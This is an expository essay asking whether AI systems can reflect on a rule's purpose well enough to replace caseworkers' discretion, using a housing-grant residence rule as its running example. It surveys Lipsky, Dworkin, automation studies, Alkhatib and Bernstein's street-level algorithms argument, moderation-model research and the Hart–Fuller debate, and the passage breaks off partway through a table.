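# Can AI systems reflect on the purpose of a task well enough to replace human discretion in public decisions?

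## Discretion in public decisions, and who exercises it

In public administration, discretion is an official's freedom to choose between permissible decisions. It includes choosing not to apply a rule as written when applying it that way would defeat its purpose. Caseworkers, benefits assessors, police officers and judges all have some discretion. Since the 1960s, governments have moved a growing share of their decisions into software, and for most of that time the software could only check conditions that somebody had specified beforehand. Recent programs can read a case file and discuss it, which reopens the old question of how much of an official's judgement a machine could take over.

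Suppose a council offers a housing grant only to applicants who have lived at their current address for at least twelve months. It added this condition to stop people moving in order to claim. One applicant moved four months ago to escape a violent partner. She does not qualify under the text of the rule, but she should given its purpose, because she did not move for the money and refusing her would do nothing to discourage people who do. The caseworker has to decide whether to approve her claim.

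### Why rules leave gaps

The standard account of people in the caseworker's position is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. Lipsky uses the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in how they do their work, such as teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and health workers. Legislators and senior officials set the main lines of policy, such as the level of a benefit and the categories of people who may claim it, but they cannot write instructions that settle every case.

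Lipsky's first reason is that some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme. A police officer cannot carry a manual for every hostile encounter. He also points out that much of this work calls for a response to the person, as when a teacher tries to see what a particular child could learn, and that sort of observation does not come in a standard format. (He adds a less flattering reason for discretion's survival. It supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being, which lends the welfare state some legitimacy.)

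Writing more rules does not reliably remove discretion. Lipsky describes welfare departments whose regulations were so encyclopaedic and changed so constantly that nobody could expect staff to follow more than the basic eligibility tests. Police officers see more infractions in a day than they could make arrests for. In both jobs, there are so many rules that staff must choose which to enforce. The amount of discretion varies, though, and an officer who handles gun permit applications may have very little.

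Together, these choices become the effective policy, because a citizen experiences the council's housing policy only as a decision in her own case. Lipsky's best example comes from the hospitals of the US Veterans Administration. The rules limited treatment to hospitalised veterans, with an exception for people who needed tests or other care before a planned admission. Few patients on the pre-admission lists were ever admitted. When the Administration began to allow outpatient treatment openly, the pre-admission list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new programme. Lipsky infers that doctors had already been treating outpatients by pretending that they would later admit them.

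The same mechanism can defeat a good policy. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects racially, told staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees objected. Some stretched the provisions for exceptions and told the applicants they favoured how to get priority, while other people's files went missing, and the plan failed. An exception clause of this kind would help the woman in the housing case, but the Boston example shows that staff can also use such clauses to favour some applicants and undermine the policy.

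Lipsky nevertheless does not want to abolish discretion. He argues that people want the law to respond to the circumstances of a particular offence, and that they want public agencies to be impartial but also to show "compassion for special circumstances". These two demands conflict, and reformers tend to restrict discretion in one period and widen it in the next. In 1980 he doubted that society was prepared to let machines make decisions about people. His doubt was as much about what people would accept as about what machines could do, so better machines alone would not refute it.

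The political theorist Bernardo Zacka, in *When the State Meets the Street*, came to a related view after eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the northeastern United States. The directives given to front-line officials are often vague or conflicting, and the public expects these officials to be efficient, fair, responsive to individuals and respectful, all at once. A caseworker who wants to be responsive will lean towards paying the housing applicant. If she also wants to be fair, she has to ask whether she would do the same for everyone with a similar story, and the queue outside limits how long she can spend checking this one.

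### What counts as discretion

Evans and Hupe (2020), in *Conceptualizing Discretion*, describe discretion as a limited degree of freedom that one body or person grants to another, for use in a particular setting and according to particular standards. The word "permissible" belongs in the definition because somebody else sets the limits. The caseworker has discretion to pay if the housing scheme lets caseworkers make exceptions. Otherwise the law gives her no power to pay, even if paying might be kinder.

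Applying a clear rule involves no discretion. An applicant who has lived at the address for three years meets the residence condition, and a caseworker who denied it would be wrong. Interpreting a vague word takes judgement, but of a limited kind. If the rule asked for a "settled home", the caseworker would have to decide whether that phrase covers a year in a hostel, but she could not replace it with a better test. This kind of interpretation cannot help the woman who fled, because no reading of "twelve months" includes four.

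The usual terms for different kinds of discretion come from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *The Model of Rules* (1967). An official has discretion in a weak sense when standards bind her but she cannot apply them mechanically. Dworkin's example is a sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has to judge who they are, and he can get it wrong. In a second weak sense, an official has discretion when nobody has the authority to review or reverse her decision. She has discretion in the strong sense when the authority has set no standard on the point, as when the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men he likes. Dworkin used the distinction to argue that judges lack strong discretion, because legal principles still bind them when no rule settles the case. Defenders of H. L. A. Hart, his main target, reject that conclusion,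 but the distinction is useful whoever is right about judges.

Even strong discretion is different from arbitrariness. Ordinary standards of good sense and fairness still apply, so a sergeant who picks five men out of spite acts badly, as does a housing official who turns an applicant away because he dislikes her manner.

If the housing scheme allows exceptions, paying the applicant looks like weak discretion, in the sense that calls for judgement. The purpose of the residence condition is itself a standard, so the caseworker has to judge whether this was the kind of move the council wanted to deter, and she may not pay everyone she pities. If a standard governs the exception, both an official and a program can get it wrong, and we can compare their errors. But that comparison depends on how clear the purpose is. If the council also wanted to save money or keep the scheme's running costs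 low, its aims conflict, and the caseworker's choice moves closer to strong discretion.

### From the front desk to the system designer

For several decades, the main effect of computers on discretion was to change who exercised it. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced this change in two Dutch agencies. The officials who awarded student grants once knew most of their applicants, sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on, and had enormous latitude over how much to award. Some of their decisions look arbitrary now. A girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

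The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But to automate one step it had to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 statute specified the assessment in great detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. From then on, a person assessed an application only if the student objected to the result.

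Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a driver could settle for a warning. Prosecutors and judges could consider why the driver had been in a hurry, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Then cameras and a central collection agency took over, under a new law that fixed the fine regardless of circumstances. The law did not permit reductions for a missing sign, and the agency had no means of making them.

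Bovens and Zouridis arranged the change as a passage through three forms of organisation:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion in applying the law | Ample | Little | None |

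The bottom right-hand cell is slightly misleading, because the discretion has passed to the program's designer. Turning a statute into conditions that a program can test involves choosing definitions, making vague terms precise and deciding which data to collect. Dutch designers built one reading of the travel-expense rules into the student-grant system, and an administrative court rejected it. In the housing scheme, the designer decided the woman's case without knowing about her, perhaps years in advance, by writing the line that compares months at the address with twelve and leaving out a box for the reason an applicant moved.

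These changes also had benefits. A program does not take into account who came by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies where the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. They limited their claim to large agencies that handle thousands of cases under if-then rules, and left open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing.

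Public decisions are increasingly automated. In the Netherlands, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), computers made 77% of child benefit decisions in 2014 and settle about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Data analysts now exercise discretion alongside system designers. They search for patterns across all the cases, and their work can influence, for example, which tax returns an inspector checks. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) also describes discretion as concentrated in a small number of designers and analysts. It adds that many users tend to trust AI outputs indiscriminately, which affects whatever discretion officials have left.

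The child benefit agency gives a case to a civil servant when the system flags a fraud risk, or when a foreign element means that data are missing. The rest count as easy, meaning that a program can match the facts to the rule. The housing applicant is an easy case by that test. Her file is complete and nothing in it suggests fraud, so the program refuses her application without anyone reviewing it.

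Front-line staff still have some discretion. Zouridis and colleagues cite research in which inspectors acted strategically to protect their discretion from new software. They also cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which concluded that automation hides discretion more than it shifts it. A sympathetic clerk who entered a false moving date for the housing applicant would be using this hidden discretion, and nobody could check her reasons.

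### Artificial discretion

When a machine only carries out its designer's choices, a person is still exercising the discretion. In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) use the term "artificial discretion" for cases in which the machine contributes more than that, because an agency uses AI to "augment or automate" the exercise of administrative discretion. They look at discretion task by task, counting any task that requires nontrivial decisions, and recommend comparing the use of AI with an official doing the same task without it.

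Young and colleagues' case for artificial discretion starts from the failings of human officials, who predict badly, decide differently when tired, and are sometimes biased or corrupt. They think automation suits tasks that take little discretion, such as issuing parking tickets. For tasks with less structure, scarce data or outcomes that are hard to define, they prefer AI as an aid to the official. They leave open where between these extremes human discretion becomes more effective, and they expect the quality of artificial discretion to change as the technology matures. Their argument from consistency needs some care, because the problem in the housing case is that a program would consistently refuse everyone with less than twelve months' residence.

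*Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (2023) argues that an algorithm does not itself exercise discretion. It says automation changes the relationships between the traditional actors and can fetter discretion that the legislature and the public expected someone to exercise. *AI and bureaucratic discretion* (2023) argues nearly the opposite, that an AI system in government often resembles an indifferent street-level bureaucrat. An agency that relies on such systems may end up with the same moral disposition everywhere, whereas a human staff would have had a mixture.

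Much of this disagreement is about what "discretion" means. If discretion is a kind of task, a program can perform it well or badly, and tests will show which. If it is a freedom that one body grants to another, it stays with the body that received it, and a program does not acquire it by producing good results. A program could reach the right answer in the housing case, and it could still be unclear whose decision that was.

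### Four kinds of system and one application

What a program would do with the application depends heavily on the type of program. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) found that researchers are often careless about this, as 41% of the 91 influential papers they reviewed drew conclusions more general than the system under study could support. Two of the five classes in their typology, "glass-box" and "black-box" systems, learn from data for a particular task and differ in whether experts can inspect what they have learned. That difference matters to someone who wants to contest a decision, but it matters less to how a program handles an unusual case, so both can be called trained classifiers here.

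A rules-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance and does not learn from data. It compares four with twelve and refuses the applicant. Its designer sets the decision boundary, the line between the cases it treats one way and those it treats another. The applicant gets her grant only if someone had already written an exception for people fleeing violence and given them a way to record that they are doing so. Several US states run rules-based benefits platforms, including Florida's ACCESS, and the failures of such platforms have typically come from coding errors in the rules.

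A trained classifier sorts cases into fixed categories based on past examples. If the council trained one on the scheme's old decisions, the line between qualifying and not qualifying would depend on what caseworkers had done and which facts had been entered as data. If they had often made exceptions for people in danger, and recorded why, the classifier might well place the applicant among those who qualify. If they had seldom met such a case, or if the reason for her move stayed in a letter that nobody coded, she would look like any other recent arrival. Either way, the classifier would sort her without taking into account what the residence condition is for. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, a real system of this type, uses a regression on historical child welfare records to score families' risk of abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein's 2019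 argument that algorithms reflect on their criteria only after they have decided fits systems like these most easily.

A language model, which has learned from large amounts of text, can use the letter itself, along with the policy and any notes on why the council adopted it. The model could write that the condition exists to deter strategic moves, that this applicant moved for her safety, and that the office should make an exception. It could also write a fluent refusal. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how it actually produced its output. They also describe MyCity, a New York City chatbot for business owners, which wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Until someone has tested a model on many other cases, a sensible paragraph about the purpose of the residence rule is therefore only weak evidence that the model can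 handle this one.

An agent is a language model that can take actions over many steps, such as opening files or submitting forms. Government use of agents is at an early stage. Estonia is upgrading its Bürokratt chatbot so that it can query public-sector data by itself, and Rystrøm and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no evaluation yet accurately measured how well agents perform administrative tasks. An agent handling the housing application might look up the previous address, ask a refuge for confirmation, record an exception and release the money. It might instead pass the case to a person before any decision, which is called escalation. Each of these choices can go wrong independently of the verdict. If an agent wrote to the previous address to confirm the dates, it could reveal to the violent partner which council the applicant now lives under, and nothing in the residence rule prevents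 this.

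## The argument that algorithms reflect only after they decide

A classifier trained on the council's old housing decisions would not consider what the residence condition is for when deciding the case of the woman who fled her partner. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) argued in *Street–Level Algorithms* that automated decisions about people share this weakness because a caseworker can rethink her criterion before she decides a case, whereas an algorithm's criterion changes, if at all, only after the decision has been issued.

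They coined the term "street-level algorithms" by analogy with Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats. It covers any system that deals directly with people and makes decisions about them, so it includes a video platform's content filter as well as a court's risk score. Set out as premises, their argument runs:

1. Some cases differ, in ways that matter, from anything the rule's authors or the training data covered. To decide such a case well, the decision-maker has to reflect on it before deciding.
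2. An algorithm's designers and its training data set its decision boundary before it meets the case.
3. Only later feedback moves that boundary, and the feedback is often a correction after a wrong decision.
4. So an algorithm decides unusual cases by a criterion that nobody has adjusted to them, and it tends to go wrong where discretion matters most.

They use "reflexivity" to mean that officials think about their own role in a situation and about what their decision will do. A police officer who comes upon something strange first recognises that he needs to make sense of it. He then finds a rationale for applying the rules, which informs what he does at the next similar incident. The argument also applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, because the reward arrives after the action.

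The word "tends" is in the conclusion because a boundary set in advance can still be correct. Alkhatib and Bernstein must therefore also assume that a boundary learned from ordinary cases will often misclassify unusual ones, and most of their paper supports this assumption.

### The loop-and-a-half delay

Their clearest example is Facebook's rule against nudity. In 2008 mothers protested because the company had acted against photographs of them breastfeeding, and it changed the rule to allow such pictures. Its moderators then encountered photographs that the new exception did not settle, such as those in which the baby was not actually feeding, or in which an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast.

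The moderators could see that the exception did not clearly cover the photograph of an older child. They debated what each answer would imply, settled where the exception should end, and only then decided whether the photograph stayed up. The refined exception applied to this photograph as well as to later ones.

Facebook later used algorithms to detect nudity, and for a classifier the order is different:

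1. Engineers train it on labelled photographs, which sets the line between the pictures it leaves up and the pictures it removes.
2. The photograph of the older child arrives, falls on the wrong side of the line, and comes down.
3. The woman who posted it may complain. If she does, somebody may mark the removal as a mistake.
4. Engineers add the correction to the training data and retrain the classifier.
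5. Another photograph of an older child arrives, and the new line leaves it up.

Steps 2 to 4 make a complete loop of decision, feedback and revision. Step 5, in which the revised criterion reaches a decision, adds another half-loop. This is one way to count what Alkhatib and Bernstein call the "loop-and-a-half delay". The first woman gains nothing from the revision unless somebody goes back to her case. In the meantime, the system may have decided hundreds of thousands of other cases by the old criterion, and if nobody complains, that criterion may never change.

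The example is less one-sided than they make it, because Facebook also changed its breastfeeding policy only after it had acted against the photographs and the mothers had protested. That happened before any algorithm was involved. Moderators reflected before deciding only in the later round, when they debated the limits of an exception they already had. The contrast holds between a classifier and a moderator who has the time and authority to think, but not between algorithms and organisations in general.

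### YouTube, crowd work and bail

YouTube's software decides whether a video is suitable for advertising, and a video that fails earns its maker nothing. It labelled videos by transgender creators as sexually explicit. Some creators took the word "transgender" out of a title, left the rest of the video alone, and found that the video could earn money again. That informal experiment is good evidence that the classifier had tied the word to sex, whatever the video was about. The same system missed fraudulent cartoons in which somebody tortured Peppa Pig at the dentist's. Alkhatib and Bernstein compare it to a police force that has to deal with street performers, whose acts are often new by design. An officer can interpret a strange act on the spot, while YouTube's software judged each day's videos by data from before. (Some creators gave up on advertising and asked their audiences for money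 through Patreon.)

Their second case is crowd work, in which people do small paid tasks online, such as transcribing audio. Software often decides whether an answer is good enough to pay for by comparing it with other workers' answers or with a stored correct one. Many tasks have several reasonable answers, though, and the software may recognise only the most common one. A factory foreman could judge whether an odd piece of work met the need, but the software can only compare it with other work. It therefore cannot tell a novel answer from a wrong one, and honest workers lose their pay. This case fits the argument best of the three, because clients often commission crowd work where no data yet exist.

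The bail case fits this argument less well. Some US courts use software that predicts whether a defendant will return for trial, and researchers have found that it recommends against bail disproportionately often for black men. Black defendants are common in American courts, so the problem is that the model has learned an old prejudice about a large group, which has little to do with when it reflects. Alkhatib and Bernstein are more convincing when they ask why we have trials at all. A legislature could in theory list the facts that matter and attach a sentence to each combination, but societies insist on a hearing largely because something relevant may turn up that nobody foresaw or could encode. Alkhatib and Bernstein conclude that even a perfectly fair and transparent algorithm would make mistakes in such cases.

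### Why more training data is not enough

Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that more training examples may not fix the classifier, because some combinations of traits are so rare that a dataset ten or a hundred times larger might add only one instance.

The arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose the council has 10,000 old decisions on file, and a new applicant's case is unusual because of six traits together, each of which one applicant in ten has. If the traits are independent, the share of applicants with all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The expected number of earlier cases like hers is

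10,000 × 0.1⁶ = 0.01

Ten times as many files would raise the expected number of matches to 0.1. A hundred times as many, or a million files, would raise it to 1, which still leaves a 37% chance of finding no match. With only three such traits, the original 10,000 files would hold about ten precedents, so the lack of matches comes from the number of traits.

Real traits are correlated. People who flee violence, for example, are more likely to have moved recently and to lack paperwork. Some combinations are therefore much more common than this multiplication would give, and others are even rarer. But rare combinations also add up. If 20,000 different one-in-a-million combinations each called for separate thought, about 2% of applicants would have one.

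The arithmetic shows that precedents will be missing, but whether that leads to an error depends on the traits. A classifier can handle a combination missing from the old files by adding up what it has learned about each trait, and often that is good enough. This goes wrong when one trait changes what another means. A recent move normally counts against a housing applicant, but if she moved to flee violence, it is a reason to help her. If hardly any of the old files contain both traits, the classifier has no basis for learning the reversal.

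Alkhatib and Bernstein's other reply is that meanings shift. Public discussion of transgender lives changed faster than YouTube's data did, and a filter for abusive posts will eventually encounter a new slur. Statisticians call a process nonstationary when the distribution behind the data changes over time. A larger sample from before the change only locates the old boundary between categories more precisely. New examples help once they exist, but by then the classifier has already decided the first cases.

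### Reflection within a single case

Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote in 2019 that "today's most advanced AIs cannot reflect on the purpose or meaning of the tasks" they optimise for. That was a fair description of the systems they studied. A bail model took in charges, criminal history and income, but no statement of what bail was for. Lipsky had held that nobody could program the essence of a street-level bureaucrat's job. Alkhatib and Bernstein agreed about the AI of their time but left open whether this would change. They named two assumptions that might fail: that algorithms need feedback or further training to update, and that they will go on misjudging unusual cases with high confidence. They saw nothing in the machine learning of the time that challenged either assumption.

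Researchers who study public services have repeated this contrast. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), for example, describes errors that an algorithm can correct only by learning from new data. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) start from a different view in *Read and Ignore*. They write that agents built on language models, unlike earlier automation, exercise discretion themselves, but without a caseworker's professional norms, accountability or local knowledge.

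Classifiers and language models both have weights, numbers produced by training that normally stay fixed while people use the system, but they get from a case to an answer differently. A classifier uses its weights to turn the case directly into a category. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, including the policy, the case file and any reasoning the model has already written. If it writes early on that the residence condition exists to deter strategic moves, that sentence becomes part of the input from which it produces the verdict.

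OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the change in content moderation. A traditional safety classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". People label thousands of examples under the policy, and the classifier infers from the labels what the policy prohibits. The newer model takes the written policy along with the post, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a conclusion. A developer can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. Such a system could have received Facebook's breastfeeding exception, and the reason for it, along with the photograph of the older child.

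In a language model, the purpose of the rule and the details of the case can, at least in principle, alter the criterion before the answer is final, so the second premise no longer holds for every kind of algorithm. One could object that the boundary is still fixed beforehand, because the weights and the input together determine how likely the model is to give each answer. But a caseworker also comes to her desk with training and habits, and nobody concludes from this that she decided the case before she opened the file.

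A model that can use a policy in this way may not do it well. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons directly from the policy. This is expected where there are many precedents, but we can infer little from it about unusual cases.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied reclaimed slurs, whose usual meaning can mislead because members of the targeted group use them among themselves with pride or affection. A rule against hate speech exists to protect these people, so removing their friendly use of a slur defeats the rule's purpose. Chance and Chang ran 300 social media posts through four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation. The systems agreed poorly with annotators from the communities concerned, who had labelled each post. Pooled agreement scores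 ran from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected at random and 1 is perfect agreement.

Chance and Chang then gave the systems that accept instructions a fuller account of what counts as reclaimed use. Four became better at identifying it, and two became worse. One of the four was ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, whose policy they amended to say that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the amendment made the model more lenient toward both uses without making it better at telling them apart. A caseworker who learned of an exception and then approved more applications of every kind would show the same pattern.

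The language models tested, such as GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, were far behind the best models of late 2026, so these scores should not be used to judge current ability. They do show that a model can be given the right exception and still use it poorly.

### Whether the written reasoning does any work

Chance and Chang also found that the definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. The word "reclamatory" came from the researchers' own prompt, and it became one of the most characteristic words in the models' explanations of why a post was derogatory. This suggests a reason to doubt that language models reflect before they decide. Perhaps the model reaches its answer in some other way, and the reasoning is only the sort of text that usually accompanies such an answer. If so, the reasoning doesn't guide the decision, and the boundary may be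 as rigid as a classifier's.

The worry is reasonable, but an examiner can test the capacity without settling it. The examiner can keep the residence condition's wording, change only its stated purpose, and see whether the decision changes. If the council had adopted the condition to reserve grants for long-standing residents, the woman's reason for moving would matter much less. If a model's decisions respond correctly to such changes over many cases, it is using the purpose, even if its explanations of its decisions are unreliable.

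Whether that is enough depends on why the first premise requires reflection. If reflection is required only to get unusual cases right, a system that gets them right by an unfamiliar route meets the requirement. But an applicant may also be entitled to know why the council refused her, and an invented explanation would not tell her that, even if the refusal was correct.

### Changing the criterion for later cases

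A caseworker who pays the woman who fled will probably remember why when the next such applicant comes in. A language model on its own retains nothing from the case, because its weights don't change, so it has to reason out any exception again. It may reach a different answer the second time. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated evaluations of identical content with an identical prompt can give different outcomes.

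So the premise about later feedback still holds for language models, but in a weaker form. Something outside the model must still supply the lesson from an earlier decision, but this no longer requires retraining. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) distinguishes between written policies and previously decided cases as material a system can receive when it makes a decision. A council could add a paragraph about domestic violence to the policy or put the woman's case in a file of precedents.

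Lu and colleagues, most of whom work for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, built a moderation system on precedents alone. It turns each new post into a structured summary and finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of about 40,000. The label of each case that is similar enough to the new post counts as a vote. If none is similar enough, the post goes to a person. To adopt a new policy, the company relabels the affected precedents without changing the models.

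They tested the system on posts about antagonism between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four risk levels. A policy change altered the correct label for a fifth of the posts. The table gives precision, the share of a system's labels that were right, averaged over the four levels.

| System | Before the policy change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Library of precedents | 84.6% | 82.9% |
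| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2% | 65.1% |
| Language model with the written policy only | 49.8% | 45.9% |

The last row is another reason not to assume that a model can apply a policy just because it has read it. The model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is mid-sized.

The precedent system counts votes and does not itself reflect, and the experts who relabelled the cases had already worked out where the new line should go. It retains their decisions for later cases, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard can reason about a post but retains none of that reasoning for the next one. A caseworker does both, which may be why Alkhatib and Bernstein treated reasoning and retention as a single ability.

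Engineers could combine the two by letting an agent record its own exceptions and consult them later. That would almost eliminate the delay, but a council might have good reason to forbid it. If the agent wrongly accepted one weak excuse for a short stay, it would then accept the same excuse from everyone who offered it, in effect setting a policy that nobody had approved.

### Where discretion gathers

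Alkhatib and Bernstein compared a person deciding alone with an algorithm deciding alone. In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (2020), Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues accept that the algorithms of the time were inflexible when making a decision, but object that algorithms rarely work in isolation. They argue that discretion is concentrated where people remain uncertain about how the algorithm operates and somebody has to step in.

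The idea comes from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French state-owned industrial monopoly where rules governed almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines. As long as they appeared to follow the rules, they could largely decide when and how to make repairs, which gave them power over the factory that nobody had intended.

Pääkkönen and colleagues find the same pattern in three studies by other researchers. American judges ignored, manipulated or openly criticised risk scores, and could do so because courts had no settled tradition of treating a score as evidence. In Los Angeles, an algorithm ranked homeless people for housing using a survey, but the staff who recorded the answers judged the same applicants differently, partly by the applicants' attitude. Crowd workers, who had no power over the software that graded them,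 used private channels to work out which answers it would accept.

This makes errors harder to diagnose. If the Los Angeles system gave a flat to the wrong person, the cause might have been a rigid formula or a clerk who disliked an applicant's manner. Appeals, Alkhatib and Bernstein's main remedy, could miss the clerk's influence if they only covered faults in the algorithm.

These studies did not involve language models, but the same point applies to such models. In the housing case, one person decides whether the letter from the refuge goes into the file, and another writes the summary of the council's aims that the model reads. Even a model that reasons flawlessly would be reasoning from that person's account of the purpose. Replacing the caseworker's judgement would therefore leave much human discretion in place, exercised by people the applicant never meets.

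### What a replacement would have to do

Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote that a machine fit to take over from officials would have to reflect, before deciding, on what is new in a case and on what its decision might lead to. Their description of how officials work implies three more abilities, which makes five:

1. Apply a rule by its purpose. Given the twelve-month condition and the council's reason for it, the system has to see that text and purpose point in different directions here, and follow the purpose if the scheme allows exceptions.
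2. Work out what a task is for. Often nobody has written the reason down, or the council has several aims that conflict, such as deterring strategic moves and saving money.
3. Notice the unusual case. The woman's form is complete, and the number four in the residence box looks like any other short stay.
4. Foresee effects. A letter to her old address could put her in danger, and an exception that anyone can claim without evidence may attract false claims.
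5. Carry the decision forward. The next applicant with the same story should get the same answer, and one whose story differs in a way that matters should not.

A system can have some of these abilities and lack others, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the rest. Giving a model a rule, its purpose and an awkward case, then asking whether an exception is due, doesn't test whether the model would notice such a case in an office, where it arrives unmarked among ordinary ones.

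Answerability is a further, non-cognitive condition. Whoever is answerable for a decision must give true reasons for it and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Skill at the five tasks may help a system give reasons, but it cannot make the system answerable, because answerability depends on what courts, legislatures and employers can demand of the decision-maker and impose on it. A caseworker, for example, is answerable from her first day, before anyone knows whether her judgement is good.

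## Applying a rule by its purpose

To replace the caseworker in the housing case, a system would have to recognize that refusing the woman who fled does not serve the purpose of the residence condition, and then make an exception if the scheme allows one. Lawyers disagree about how often officials should reason this way. This affects how we test machines, because an answer that one lawyer marks as a mistake may be what another wants from a good judge.

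### Why text and purpose come apart

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. A lawmaker therefore writes for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes go wrong. When it does, the decision-maker should correct it by deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had been present. Aristotle called this correction equity and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

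Hart (1958) gave the best-known modern version of the problem in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. He imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but people could argue about roller skates or a toy car. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning, with a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. Judges can simply apply the rule to cases in the core, but they have to consider what the law ought to be when a case falls in the penumbra.

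Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that nobody can apply even the core of a rule without some idea of what the rule is for. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working Second World War army truck on a pedestal in the park. The truck is a vehicle, but it is not obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller's next, clearer example is a law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One fell asleep sitting upright while waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the second man and frees the first has been unfaithful to the law.

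Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Fuller saw the problem correctly but was wrong about language. Fuller's truck is a good example only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule relevant. So words have meaning apart from a rule's purpose, which is why text and purpose can conflict. Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, saw a strong consensus among legal theorists on Hart's side. But one can agree with Hart that the passenger was asleep and still think the judge should let him go.

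Fuller's two men illustrate two ways a rule can miss its purpose. In an earlier book, *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer called a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases its purpose does not, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases its purpose covers. The twelve-month residence condition is both, because it excludes the woman who fled and admits a man who moved thirteen months ago to get the grant and then waited. The council cares why people move, but it wrote a rule about dates because they are much easier to check than motives.

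This doesn't prove that officials should always follow a rule's purpose. Formalism means deciding by the stated law alone, whatever one thinks of the result. Schauer defends it where precise language can guide people and limit what officials do, but not where a judge uses it to hide a choice he made. He also cites Cass Sunstein's defence of formalism in settings where it produces fewer errors. The council might reasonably tell its caseworkers to stick to the dates if they were bad at distinguishing strategic movers from everyone else.

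### Reading a rule and setting it aside

A caseworker who uses a rule's purpose to interpret a vague phrase, such as "settled home", is still applying the rule. Setting the rule aside means accepting that the applicant fails the condition and paying her anyway, under a power to make exceptions.

Schauer's example of a clear conflict is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case from 1889. Elmer Palmer had murdered his grandfather, whose will left him property. The state's law on wills made no exception for murderers. Both the majority and the dissenting judge accepted that the statute, read literally, gave Palmer the property, but the majority refused to let him have it.

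It can be hard to distinguish interpreting a rule from departing from its wording. Fuller suggests that a judge might interpret "sleep" in the station law as something like spreading oneself out on a bench to spend the night. This makes freeing the passenger look like interpretation, but few people would accept that definition of "sleep".

When testing machines, it is easy to confuse judging whether a rule was broken with deciding what to do about it. Someone may believe that a blind man broke a restaurant's "no dogs" rule by bringing in his guide dog, and also that the staff should serve him. If we ask them only whether he broke the rule, we don't learn what they would have done.

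### Guide dogs, monkeys and thirteen models

The question with the most evidence, however, is whether somebody broke a rule. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 13 language models this question across five experiments. Each story gives a rule and its purpose, then describes characters who break only the rule's wording, defeat only its purpose, do both, or do neither. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. The table pairs that story's characters with equivalent applicants for the housing grant.

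| | "No dogs" in the restaurant | Twelve months at the address |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the text and defeats the purpose | Joe brings his unruly dog | Moved four months ago in order to claim |
| Breaks the text only | Derek, who is blind, brings his well-trained guide dog | Moved four months ago to escape violence |
| Defeats the purpose only | Bill brings his naughty monkey | Moved thirteen months ago in order to claim |
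| Does neither | Steve has dinner with colleagues | Has lived there for years |

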